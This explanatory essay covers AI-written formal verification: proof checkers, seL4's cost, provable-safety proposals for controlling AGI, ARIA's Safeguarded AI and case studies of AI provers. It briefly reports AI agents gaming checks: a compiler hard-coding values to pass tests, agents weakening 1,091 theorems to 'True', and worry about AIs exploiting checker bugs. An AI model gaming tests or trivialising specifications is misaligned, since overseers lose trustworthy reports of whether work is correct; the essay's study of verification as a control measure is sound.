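# Can AI-written proofs of cryptographic and safety properties keep pace with AI capabilities?

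## What a formal proof about software is and why it took years by hand

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system has a stated property, with a machine checking every step. The system may be an operating system, an encryption routine or a safety mechanism that stops a machine when a sensor fails. Engineers use formal verification where a single error would do serious damage. Most other software goes without it because, until recently, people wrote the proofs by hand, and a few thousand lines of code could take a team of specialists years. AI systems now write such proofs too. Whether they can do so fast enough to keep up with AI capabilities, which change within months, depends partly on what a proof consists of and which parts take the most work.

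### Specification, proof and checker

Every formal proof about software starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. "The program sorts the list" is too vague, so a specification for sorting requires that each element of the output is no larger than the next, and that the output contains exactly the elements of the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. A specification may define the correct output for every input, and code that always produces that output is functionally correct. Or it may rule out a single danger, such as reading memory outside the program's own data.

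People write the proof in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. The user states a theorem, the assistant displays what remains to prove, and the user enters commands called tactics ("argue by induction on the length of the list"), each of which closes the goal or breaks it into smaller ones. In Rocq and Lean, these commands produce a complete record of elementary inferences, which a small component called the proof checker, or kernel, checks and accepts or rejects. Isabelle provides the same assurance by allowing only its kernel to create theorems. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, covers only tools built around such a small kernel. Tactics can be clumsy or even faulty without letting an invalid proof through, because the checker would reject it. For the same reason, a proof's validity does not depend on whether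 it was written by a person or by an AI prover, meaning an AI system that writes proofs for a proof checker to accept or reject.

An accepted proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to hold in reality but that the proof does not itself establish. Ringer and colleagues include in it the formal models of system components, the components that nobody has modeled (such as a linker), and the tools that check the proof. The most important model is usually the machine model, a mathematical description of the processor and operating system on which the program is supposed to run.

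Testing provides evidence only about the inputs that are tried. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, while a fuzzer automatically runs it on large numbers of random inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly six centuries. A proof covers all of them because its argument holds for an arbitrary input.

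Ringer and colleagues report that Csmith, a fuzzer that tests compilers on randomly generated C programs, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Tests do have the advantage of running the real program on a real machine, so they exercise parts of the trusted base that are assumed correct in the proof.

### A small example: binary search

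Binary search looks for a value in a sorted array by halving the range in which the value could still be. The program below is a simplified form of one that Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, gives from the standard library of the language Java:

```
low = 0;  high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2          (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < key:       low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  high = mid - 1
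    else:                  return mid
return "not found"
```

The specification's condition is that the array is sorted, meaning a[0] ≤ a[1] ≤ … ≤ a[n−1]. Its promise is that the program stops and returns either a position i with a[i] = key or, if no position holds the key, "not found".

Since the loop may run any number of times, checking rounds one by one gets nowhere. The standard device is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and that every round preserves, so that it is still true when the loop ends. Here it reads:

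*Every element to the left of position low is smaller than the key, and every element to the right of position high is larger than the key.*

Before the first round, there are no elements to the left of position 0 or to the right of position n−1, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at the start of some round, and a[mid] < key. Because the array is sorted, every element up to and including mid is smaller than the key, so moving low to mid + 1 keeps the invariant true. The case a[mid] > key is symmetric. If a[mid] equals the key, the program returns a correct position. If the loop ends without returning, then low > high, so every position lies to the left of low or to the right of high. By the invariant, none of these positions holds the key, so "not found" is the right answer.

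The proof must still show that the program stops and never looks outside the array. Both follow from the inequality low ≤ mid ≤ high. If it holds, each round removes at least position mid from the range, so the range eventually runs out, and mid always lies between 0 and n−1. The inequality looks too obvious to need proof, since the average of two numbers lies between them.

On a real machine it can fail. Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits, so the largest is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If an array has 1.5 billion elements and the key is near the end, mid is 749,999,999 in the first round and low moves to 750,000,000. In the second round low + high should be 2,249,999,999, which is too large, so the sum wraps round to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is about minus one billion, and the program tries to read an element at a negative position. Java stops with an error, while Bloch notes that in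 C the results are unpredictable. The sum can overflow once an array has about 2³⁰ elements, a little over a billion.

Jon Bentley proved this algorithm correct and tested it in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, but the flaw went unnoticed for two decades. The same line sat in Java's library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The proof above is valid for integers of unlimited size, and a proof assistant would accept it in that form. The error is in the machine model. If the model includes 32-bit arithmetic, the proof must also show that low + high never exceeds 2³¹ − 1, and nothing in the specification implies that. SBV, a verification library for Haskell, reports the overflow at this addition. The engineer can then limit the specification to arrays of at most 2³⁰ elements, or compute the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2, which never forms the large sum.

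Bloch concludes that proving a program correct is not enough and that one has to test it too. This is sensible, but testing would not have helped Bentley much, because the overflow cannot occur in an array of fewer than a billion elements, and nobody had an array that large in the 1980s.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Finding the invariant took some thought, and no tool can do that thinking for every program and every specification. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, concerns properties of what a program does when it runs, rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether it has the property.

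A procedure that could tell whether any given program is a correct binary search could also tell whether any program stops on a given input. For any program A and input x, we can build a new program that runs A on x, discards the result, and then performs a correct binary search. The new program meets the specification exactly when A stops on x, so checking it would reveal whether A stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can decide this for all programs and inputs.

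The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. A given program may still have a proof, and the proof for binary search fits on half a page. Engineers can also do things the theorem doesn't account for, such as adding invariants to the code as hints, writing in a restricted style that makes proofs easier, and discarding a program whose proof fails, even if the program is correct. The theorem does imply that the search for a proof has no general guarantee of success, but checking a finished proof is mechanical.

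### The cost of seL4

The best-documented measure of how much work this search took by hand comes from seL4, a microkernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in Isabelle that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification allows. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct.

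The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof has 200,000 lines, roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, and took about 20 person-years. Each line of C therefore required 23 lines of proof and, at 220 working days a year, half a day of expert work. Kleppmann (2025) gives the same half-day figure in *Prediction*.

This figure could arguably be lower or higher. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and counting only the remaining 11 gives a little over a quarter of a day per line. On the other hand, the proof leaves out 1,200 lines of start-up code, and dividing the full effort by the 7,500 lines it covers gives about 0.6 days per line. Designing and writing the kernel, including a prototype in Haskell, took 2.2 person-years, so the proof took about nine times as much work as the program, or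 five times without the tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need 6 person-years of proof, still nearly three times the effort of writing it.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification. In one place, the code compared a value with NULL, but the hardware signals "no interrupt" with 0xFF.

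### Where the labour went

The proof has two stages, from the abstract specification to a detailed design and from there to the C code. The first stage took Klein and colleagues 8 person-years, 80 percent of which went into establishing more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated. A kernel invariant has to hold across every operation the kernel can perform, whereas the one for binary search only has to hold for a single loop. Suppose the kernel keeps waiting threads in a list in which each entry points to its neighbours on both sides. Stating that the pointers match up is easy, but proving it means showing that no code anywhere in the kernel, including code that has nothing to do with the list, corrupts them. Some invariants also fail briefly while an entry is being added or removed, and the proof has to track when they hold again.

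Getting from the invariants to the final theorem takes thousands of lemmas, small theorems used to prove larger ones. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large Isabelle developments, whose proofs totalled about 215,000 lines, or about 14 lines per lemma. It found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. A statement twice as long therefore needs a proof about four times as long, and about four times the labour, since the group's earlier work had found effort to be proportional to proof size. The data come from hand-written Isabelle proofs, so the exact relationship may not carry over to other tools, but it suggests why verification that looked manageable on small examples took so much work on real systems.

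Reasoning about memory adds to the work. In C, two pointers may refer to the same place, so writing through one can change the data behind the other. After a write through one pointer, someone has to prove that the two do not overlap before relying on anything already proved about the other pointer's data. Klein and colleagues also modelled memory as the hardware provides it, as untyped bytes at numbered addresses, and had to build a more convenient view on top. To simplify the proof, they kept some features of C out of the kernel, including goto statements and pointers to local variables. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026), an account of verification work at Microsoft, names reasoning about memory and the unpredictability of proof automation as the reasons why verifying code in C-like languages is "orders-of-magnitude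 harder" than writing it.

When verified code changes, the proof must be updated, and the effort depends more on how many invariants the change touches than on how many lines it alters. For seL4, Klein and colleagues found that local optimisations were easy to re-verify. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof work. In the worst case, a new kind of single-use access right changed less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, which took about one person-year to repair, or 17 percent of the original effort. However, verified code also needs fewer changes, because there are no implementation bugs to fix.

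Proofs can also break for more trivial reasons. Rocq names hypotheses automatically if the user doesn't, so a small edit to a theorem can change those names and break every later step that uses the old ones. Ringer and colleagues describe early tools for repairing proofs automatically, but at the time of their survey these handled only simple changes. They also quote a later review of seL4 that describes the proof as a "powerful disincentive" to changing the kernel at all. For software that must keep changing to meet new threats, this may matter more than the effort of writing the first proof.

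### Other early landmarks

CompCert, the compiler that held up against Csmith, has a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports that the compiler and its proof took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler itself makes up 14 percent of those lines and the correctness proof 76 percent, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler.

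*HACL∗*, by Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, did something similar for cryptography. The team produced about 7,000 lines of verified C from 23,000 lines of code and proof, and began moving parts of it into the cryptographic library that Firefox uses. A simple cipher or hash function took about a person-week, while algorithms that compute with very large numbers took several person-months. The proofs are short by seL4's standards partly because an automatic solver filled in many of the steps, but this means that the solver must also be trusted.

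These projects verified small programs, and the HACL\* team chose its algorithms with size in mind. Zinzindohoué and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify all of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library with hundreds of thousands of lines. At seL4's rate, 200,000 lines would take around 450 person-years. Skilled people were also scarce. Kleppmann's estimate, which he calls a wild guess, is that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. He also argues that for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs was lower than the cost of proving them absent.

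A team verifying a slowly changing kernel or compiler could wait years for its proof, but AI capabilities change in months. Ho and colleagues went through five successive AI models during a single verification project. Early in that project, they spent about six months proving one layer of one encryption algorithm. An AI agent now needs about a week, plus a few days of human review, to formalise, write and verify a whole additional algorithm. A proof that took as long as seL4's would describe a system that its developers had long since replaced, or protect software against attackers whose tools had improved several times over since the proof began.

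## The argument that AI provers can arrive in time

People who think verification can keep up start from an observation about labour. Most of the work on seL4 went into its proof, and AI can now write proofs. The same progress that shortens the time available therefore also supplies the workers, and a delay of years could shrink to weeks. For this to protect anyone from dangerous AI, five premises have to be true:

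1. Writing the proof is the main cost of verification, and AI can do it. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof about the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. However, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that cheaper proofs have already moved the bottleneck to specifications, models and assumptions.
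2. A small checker makes it safe to accept proofs from an AI that nobody trusts. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with the worry that an AI might have exploited a bug in the checker itself.
3. People can write down correctly the property that matters. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, which strains the peer review that used to catch trivial specifications.
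4. Such proofs can reach the systems that pose the danger, including AI systems. Sceptics doubt that anyone can describe a large neural network, or the physical world in which it acts, precisely enough to prove that it is safe.
5. All this happens before the dangerous capabilities do their harm. Attackers benefit from the same progress, and according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can already find and exploit bugs easily.

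A company that only wants fewer bugs in its software needs the first three premises to be true, but keeping a hostile AI under control requires all five.

### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

A proof checker processes a proof as a string of symbols. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Even with only two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Checking one string requires reading it only once. The checker for Metamath, a deliberately simple proof system, is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

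Provers don't search blindly. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the main way to shorten the search, which is to split the problem. If the prover guesses a correct halfway statement, it can look for two proofs of 50 symbols instead of one of 100. That leaves 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰ candidates, which take 26 days to search at the same speed. The hard part is then guessing a good halfway statement, such as the loop invariant for binary search or the invariants that took up much of the work on seL4.

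A more capable AI makes better guesses, so it finds proofs that a weaker one would miss. The checker doesn't have to improve. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes the kernel needed for this checking as a few thousand lines of code, small enough for people to audit completely. De Moura has a stake because he created Lean, but the point applies to any proof assistant with a small kernel. A stronger AI may write much longer proofs, which take more computer time to check, but nobody has to understand them.

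Nobody has to trust the AI either. Kleppmann considers proof scripts one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any made-up step and the AI just tries again. The checker would also reject an invalid proof from an AI that was trying to deceive its users. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker. As a further safeguard, Lean (2026) hosts several independently written proof-checking kernels, since a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug in at least one.

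Tests offer much weaker protection than proofs against an AI that looks for shortcuts. De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. Parts of it use fixed values only to pass its test suite. This trick can't satisfy a proof that covers every input, so a proof checker is also useful in training. David Dalrymple, then director of a British research programme on verified AI, argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a checker's verdict is much harder to "reward hack", meaning to score well on without doing the task.

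The asymmetry extends beyond programs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to show that a physical system is stable. The function assigns a number, similar to an energy, to every state of the system. If the number is lowest at the desired state and falls along every path from other states, the system will settle into the desired state. Finding such a function by hand may be infeasible for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but researchers can train a second network to serve as the function. Checking that it has the required properties is far easier than finding it.

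However, the checker only compares the proof with the specification, and nothing compares the specification with what people wanted. In an experiment that de Moura describes, Anthropic's model Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte. A program that returned its input unchanged at both steps would satisfy the same theorem. Claude's version does compress files, and it passed the library's existing tests, but the theorem alone does not establish that it compresses anything.

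More capable AI does not remove this limit. Ammann observes that as proofs become longer and easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to read. Kleppmann accepts that the challenge will move to specifications, but regards this as progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He expects AI to help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and calls the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable.

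De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that it always gives the same result as the slow one. This suits compression or sorting, where a simple version exists. It helps less with a voting system or an AI safety monitor, where, as de Moura notes, people must first decide what "correct" means.

### Proof as the only path to control

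Tegmark and Omohundro make the most ambitious version of the argument. They call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's).

Companies train their models to behave well, but if that training only makes bad behaviour rarer, anyone who finds the right prompt can still trigger it. Anyone can also retrain an openly published model for harmful purposes. The argument therefore starts from the premise that safeguards must hold even against an AGI that is actively looking for a way round them.

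The next step uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since even the largest computer has a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it. So people need infrastructure that can be proved safe. They also need the proof itself, because otherwise they would have to rely on other evidence, which an adversary can fake.

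In practice, this would mean proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a given specification, and secure hardware checks the proof and runs only programs whose proofs are valid. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AGI and the factories that make them. If terrorists used an AGI to design a virus, the DNA synthesis machine would not make it without a proof of safety, and the drones meant to spread it would not take off. People would keep control of the specifications, and AI would help make them complete.

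Gödel's theorem supports the argument less than it seems to, because it does not guarantee a proof short enough to write down. A single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so a proof that goes through them one by one exists in principle, but nobody could ever write it out. A system can therefore be safe without having a proof that any person or AI will find. The theorem also applies only to a mathematical description of the system, and an attacker who opens the casing and rewires the chip may be doing something the description leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem.

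Tegmark and Omohundro use the word "only" to mean that no other approach can guarantee control. Someone willing to accept a small but unproved risk could still choose another approach, though they would reply that a guarantee is worth even great expense when human survival is at stake.

They propose to avoid the difficulty of proving things about neural networks mostly by not deploying them. A network's inner workings are too messy to verify easily, so they would use networks to discover how to do a task, then have AI rewrite that knowledge as ordinary code with a proof. They concede that an AI may need to reach AGI before it can rewrite everything it knows this way, and that some researchers think this would be too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI extract the knowledge from outside, using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers.

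Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, also conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. If so, extraction would work best on the most capable systems, which would help with controlling them. But the method would mature only as those systems appeared, so the conjecture gives little reason to expect it in time. The progress Tegmark reports is on the easier problem of proving that existing code meets its specification, where AI's success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in one year.

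### Verification as ordinary engineering

Kleppmann's more modest prediction, from December 2025, is that formal verification will become a normal part of software engineering. He does not claim that it will contain a hostile AI. His reasoning is mainly economic: once AI makes proofs cheaper than the bugs they prevent, verification becomes worthwhile for far more software.

AI also raises the demand for proofs, because somebody has to review the code it writes. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people read it. A proof also makes up for the unreliability of language models, since the checker accepts only exact reasoning. When he wrote, specialists still had to guide the AI, but he thought the process could become fully automatic within a few years. He suspected that engineering culture would then be the main obstacle.

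Keles wrote in November 2026 that AI had already made verification mainstream, and mentioned a single project for which Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) describes similar excitement among engineers and adds a business reason, that once programs can be written very quickly, the remaining gains lie in making sure they are correct. Much of this evidence is about interest in verification, such as new companies, Google searches and well-known developers talking about proofs. It supports Kleppmann's claims about cost and enthusiasm, but does not show how much of the software in daily use has a proof.

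De Moura puts more weight on speed. In February 2026, he cited reports from Google and Microsoft that AI generated 25 to 30 percent of their new code, and argued that people stop reviewing code carefully when it is good enough most of the time. Even before that, human reviewers missed Heartbleed, a bug in the cryptographic library OpenSSL that exposed private data, for two years. With AI, attackers could also plant subtle flaws in everything a model writes by tampering with its training data. De Moura concludes that software quality will get worse unless verification grows as fast as code generation. C compilers give an idea of the gap, since AI agents spent two weeks on their unverified one, while CompCert and its proof took about three person-years.

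### ARIA's change of plan

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), now starts from the same gap, though it originally had a different starting point. In *Safeguarded AI*, the first version of the programme's thesis, Dalrymple (2024) wanted to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to persuade the world to deploy it only in that way. The proposal belongs to a family of ideas called Guaranteed Safe AI.

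The central idea was a "gatekeeper". AI would help experts build a world model, a mathematical description of an AI system's environment, and teams of people would audit it. AI would then search for a proof that the system's actions keep the probability of harm in that world model below a stated limit, and a formally verified checker would examine the proof. Developers would also train the AI system into a form that such proofs could handle. Dalrymple preferred this to testing because tests cover only some of the situations an AI system will meet, and users can use it in ways that no tester tried.

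He also had a political aim. In his simplified game-theoretic model, if governments and companies believed that guaranteed AI could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and meanwhile provide more than 5 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI, it would be rational for each to hold back as long as the others did.

By November 2025, AI had advanced faster than the plan assumed. Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the programme needed, so there was little point in funding a specialist team to develop those skills. ARIA dropped that part of the programme and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof.

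Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new aims in version 2 of the thesis in May 2026. She argues that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than a human team once produced in months, while methods of verifying it have fallen behind. She wants open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents produce formal models and proofs, and let a small human team direct and audit them. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

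The first application is cybersecurity. In HACMS, an earlier American military programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Ammann hopes that AI can make such protection affordable for much larger systems. Power grids, medical devices and other physical systems, some containing neural networks, are to follow as the tools improve.

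The revision makes the argument depend less on proofs about the most powerful AI systems, because a verified network service can resist an attack even if no one understands the AI behind it. It also shows that faster AI progress brought both proof skills and the need for them sooner than ARIA had planned for. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann leaves open how much AI can help if it becomes less reliable or harder to steer. A checker that rejects an uncooperative AI's bad proofs still cannot make it produce good ones.

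## How AI systems write proofs that a machine can check

An AI prover writes a proof, runs the proof checker, reads the error and tries again until the checker accepts, much as a programmer works with a compiler. This works very well when each error shows how to fix it, but much less well when the whole approach is wrong.

### The working loop

*Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the loop for Lean. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so a file can compile while parts of it are still unproved. The agent finds the theorems that end in "sorry" and sketches a proof of each in ordinary language. It then writes each step of the sketch as a separate Lean statement, again with "sorry" as its proof, which splits one hard goal into several easier ones. For each statement, it has Lean display the goal, searches Lean's mathematical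 library for theorems that might help, and replaces the "sorry" with tactics. Then it runs the checker and repairs whatever fails. A separate agent, which cannot edit anything, examines the finished file because the first agent sometimes stops while errors remain.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, illustrate the repair step with a very short goal: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. Written out in Rocq, a failed attempt looks like this:

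```
Lemma and_swap (P Q : Prop) : P /\ Q -> Q /\ P.
Proof.
  intros [HP HQ].    (* HP is a proof of P, HQ a proof of Q *)
  split.             (* two goals remain: first Q, then P *)
  - exact HP.
```

The last line offers a proof of P where the goal is Q. Rocq stops there, and the agent receives the line number, the error message and the goal that was open at that point:

```
line 5:     The term "HP" has type "P" while it is expected to have type "Q".
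open goal:  Q
```

With this information the repair is easy. The agent uses HQ for the first goal and HP for the second:

```
  - exact HQ.
  - exact HP.
Qed.
```

A report that said only "proof failed" would not have told the agent what went wrong. The harness, the program that runs the checker and returns these reports, also has to enforce a few rules. Some tactics run forever without producing an error, so Kan and colleagues stop any tactic after 300 seconds and report where it got stuck. Their harness rejects proofs that use "Admitted", Rocq's counterpart of "sorry", and checks that the agent has not deleted or weakened the lemma it was asked to prove. The agent gets up to 30 retries, all in the same session, so it can see what it has already tried.

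Agents do not always work in the order a person would. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (UW PLSE, 2026) describes a researcher building a Lean proof with an agent. The researcher normally starts from the theorem and works downwards, leaving a "sorry" for each unfinished case, but the agent wrote a small, rough proof and expanded it from the middle as it found cases it had missed. It also kept using outdated tactics, presumably because it had learned from older Lean code. Searching the current library, as Breen and colleagues have their agent do, helps with the similar problem of outdated theorem names.

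### From single steps to coding agents

Earlier AI provers had much less freedom. From about 2019, researchers trained neural networks on human proofs to predict the next tactic for a given goal. A search program tried the most likely tactics, then repeated the process on the most promising of the new goals they produced. The method depended heavily on how good the network's guesses were. ASTactic, an early example, proved 12.2 percent of 13,137 theorems from Rocq projects.

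Large language models could write a whole proof at once. PALM, from 2024, had a model do this and then applied fixed repair rules, backtracking where they failed. It proved 40.4 percent of 10,842 theorems. Cobblestone, from 2026, divided each goal into smaller ones and proved 48 percent of a sample of 100 theorems. Kan and colleagues, who collected these figures, report that earlier Rocq systems proved between 12 and 48 percent of theorems overall, though on different sets.

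In most of these systems, a program around the model decided when to look something up, backtrack or attempt a repair. According to *ProofCoder* (2026), an agent called AutoRocq improved substantially after its developers left more of these decisions to the model. Coding agents leave the most decisions to the model. They are language models that can read and edit files and run commands, built for everyday programming. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes its author's surprise that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps alone, although it still needed a human "project manager".

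### A coding agent on 4,257 lemmas

In July 2026, Kan and colleagues tested whether a coding agent needs special machinery for proofs. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, one lemma at a time and let it choose its approach. Their main test was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory, where proving a single lemma can take an expert hours or days. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, kept the statements, and cut the agent off from the internet and earlier versions of the files. They ran the same experiment on proofs about Rust's standard library, on a Rocq library about regular languages (reglang), and on part of an unfinished Lean version of Iris.

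| Test set | Lemmas | Proved | Proved at first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core | 4,257 | all | 79.2% | 28 |
| Rust standard library | 217 | all | 73% | 13 |
| reglang | 318 | all | 75.5% | 6 |
| Iris in Lean | 72 | all | 90.3% | 1 |

The Iris core took about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days, with no human help after the start. Each lemma took a little over five minutes on average, and the hardest took 4.7 hours. The team used a flat-rate subscription and does not report a total cost in dollars.

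Only reglang allows a direct comparison with earlier work. Rango, a 2025 system, had proved barely one in eight of reglang's theorems. Kan and colleagues conclude that hand-designed proof strategies are unnecessary and even limiting. But they changed the model and the method together, so their experiment does not fully separate the effect of the new method from that of a better model. The model clearly matters, because with the same harness, the open model Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas in one file but took about seven times as long as Claude. It also often failed on lemmas whose proofs run beyond 50 lines, while Claude completed proofs of more than 200 lines.

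Iris is public, so Claude may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues respond that Claude's proofs differ from the originals, apart from trivial one-liners. The 72 Lean lemmas had no existing Lean proofs that Claude could have memorized, although Rocq proofs of the same facts exist.

A more important limit is that the agent worked inside a finished design. Iris's developers had spent more than ten years finding the right definitions and breaking the theory into lemmas, and the agent could see all of this work except the one proof it had to write. It typically found a similar lemma nearby and adapted its proof. The Lean results show how much the breakdown matters. The part of Iris that is divided into 72 lemmas in Lean has only 49 in Rocq, and the agent proved only 75.5 percent of those 49 at the first attempt. Choosing and proving the invariants took much of the labour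 on seL4, and this experiment leaves the choice of invariants to people.

### Porting CompCert to Lean

In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the whole verified core of the C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean. The core has grown to 149,038 lines of Rocq. Its proofs depend on one another, and none of its proof scripts run in Lean. One author directed many OpenAI coding agents working in parallel and finished in about six weeks.

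The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements and left most of the proofs open. Other agents then compared the translation with the original, because an error in a shared definition could spoil thousands of later proofs. In the first comparison, they found that the translating agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove. After eleven broad rounds of review and repair, agents began on the 4,908 proof obligations, up to four at a time from the same file. They had completed all but 471 when the expert stopped the automatic run and opened guided sessions for the rest. In these, the expert picked files, allowed more time and started new sessions when old ones grew too long, but supplied no proof ideas.

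Wang and colleagues classified all 1,071 messages that people sent to the agents. 951 organised the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical content, and only three gave technical direction, one of which the agent had to correct. The count somewhat understates the expert's influence, since an expert can redirect an agent just by asking why a proof fails. Even so, the agents received very little technical help for a compiler whose original version and proof took three person-years.

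The agents processed at least 83.5 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Most of these came from rereading material the system had already stored. Reviewing and repairing the translation, to make sure that the statements were right, took 59 percent of the total. The automatic run that proved most of the statements took less than half as much, about a quarter of the total.

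No theorem establishes that the Lean compiler matches the Rocq one. The evidence that they match comes from the reviews and from tests in which both compilers produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs. The reviews were incomplete, because in the last round 25 of the 166 units had no accepted result and the expert waived the final checks.

### Why porting is easier than finding a proof

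Someone porting CompCert starts with its definitions, along with invariants and thousands of intermediate lemmas that are known to be true. This makes failures much easier to interpret. When agents could not prove one theorem about floating-point numbers, they found a counterexample. The original theorem had a proof, so the error had to be in the translation, which had dropped two assumptions about the number format. In a new proof, a counterexample could mean that the program, the specification or an invariant is wrong. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, which describes an AI port of a Rocq textbook to Lean, adds that in a port nobody has to decide case by case what counts as correct.

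Porting a proof can require changing how it represents data. CompCert uses an infinite list of events to describe a program that runs forever. Rocq supports this kind of data directly but Lean does not, so the agents represented the list as a function that returns the event at any given position, then proved that the later arguments still worked. Models still do poorly when they get only one attempt. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 translated only 36 of 696 proofs between proof assistants this way.

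Anthropic's agents had the same advantage when they formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. The development was very long, but mathematicians had already written down the proof it followed. The mathematician who has £1 million to do this work over five years told The Next Web that the result "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing" (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). The six billion tokens of output would cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable Claude model.

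### A new proof for the Move language

Move is a programming language for smart contracts, which are programs that manage money on a blockchain. Its borrow checker rejects any program that could follow a reference to data that no longer exists. A fault in the checker might let an attacker steal funds, so Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues designed a new one and proved in Lean that the programs it accepts never follow such a reference (*Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions*, 2026). They had no proof on paper to follow. One of them, Ilya Sergey, wrote the typing rules, which determine what the checker accepts, and Claude Code produced most of the rest of the 39,000 lines of Lean.

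The active work took 27 working days. This excludes occasional exploratory work from May 2024 onwards, which is included in the timeline in Sergey (2026), *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker*. Lean's developers estimate that the work would have taken five to six months without AI, while Nowacki and colleagues estimate a person-year. By these figures, AI made the work about four to eight times faster, somewhat less than the order-of-magnitude speedup they expect for experts in general.

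The core of the proof is an invariant with 35 clauses about the state of a running program. Each of 41 typing rules has to preserve every clause. Claude proposed most of the clauses by suggesting ways to strengthen the invariant when a case failed. Sergey accepted, reworded or rejected its suggestions.

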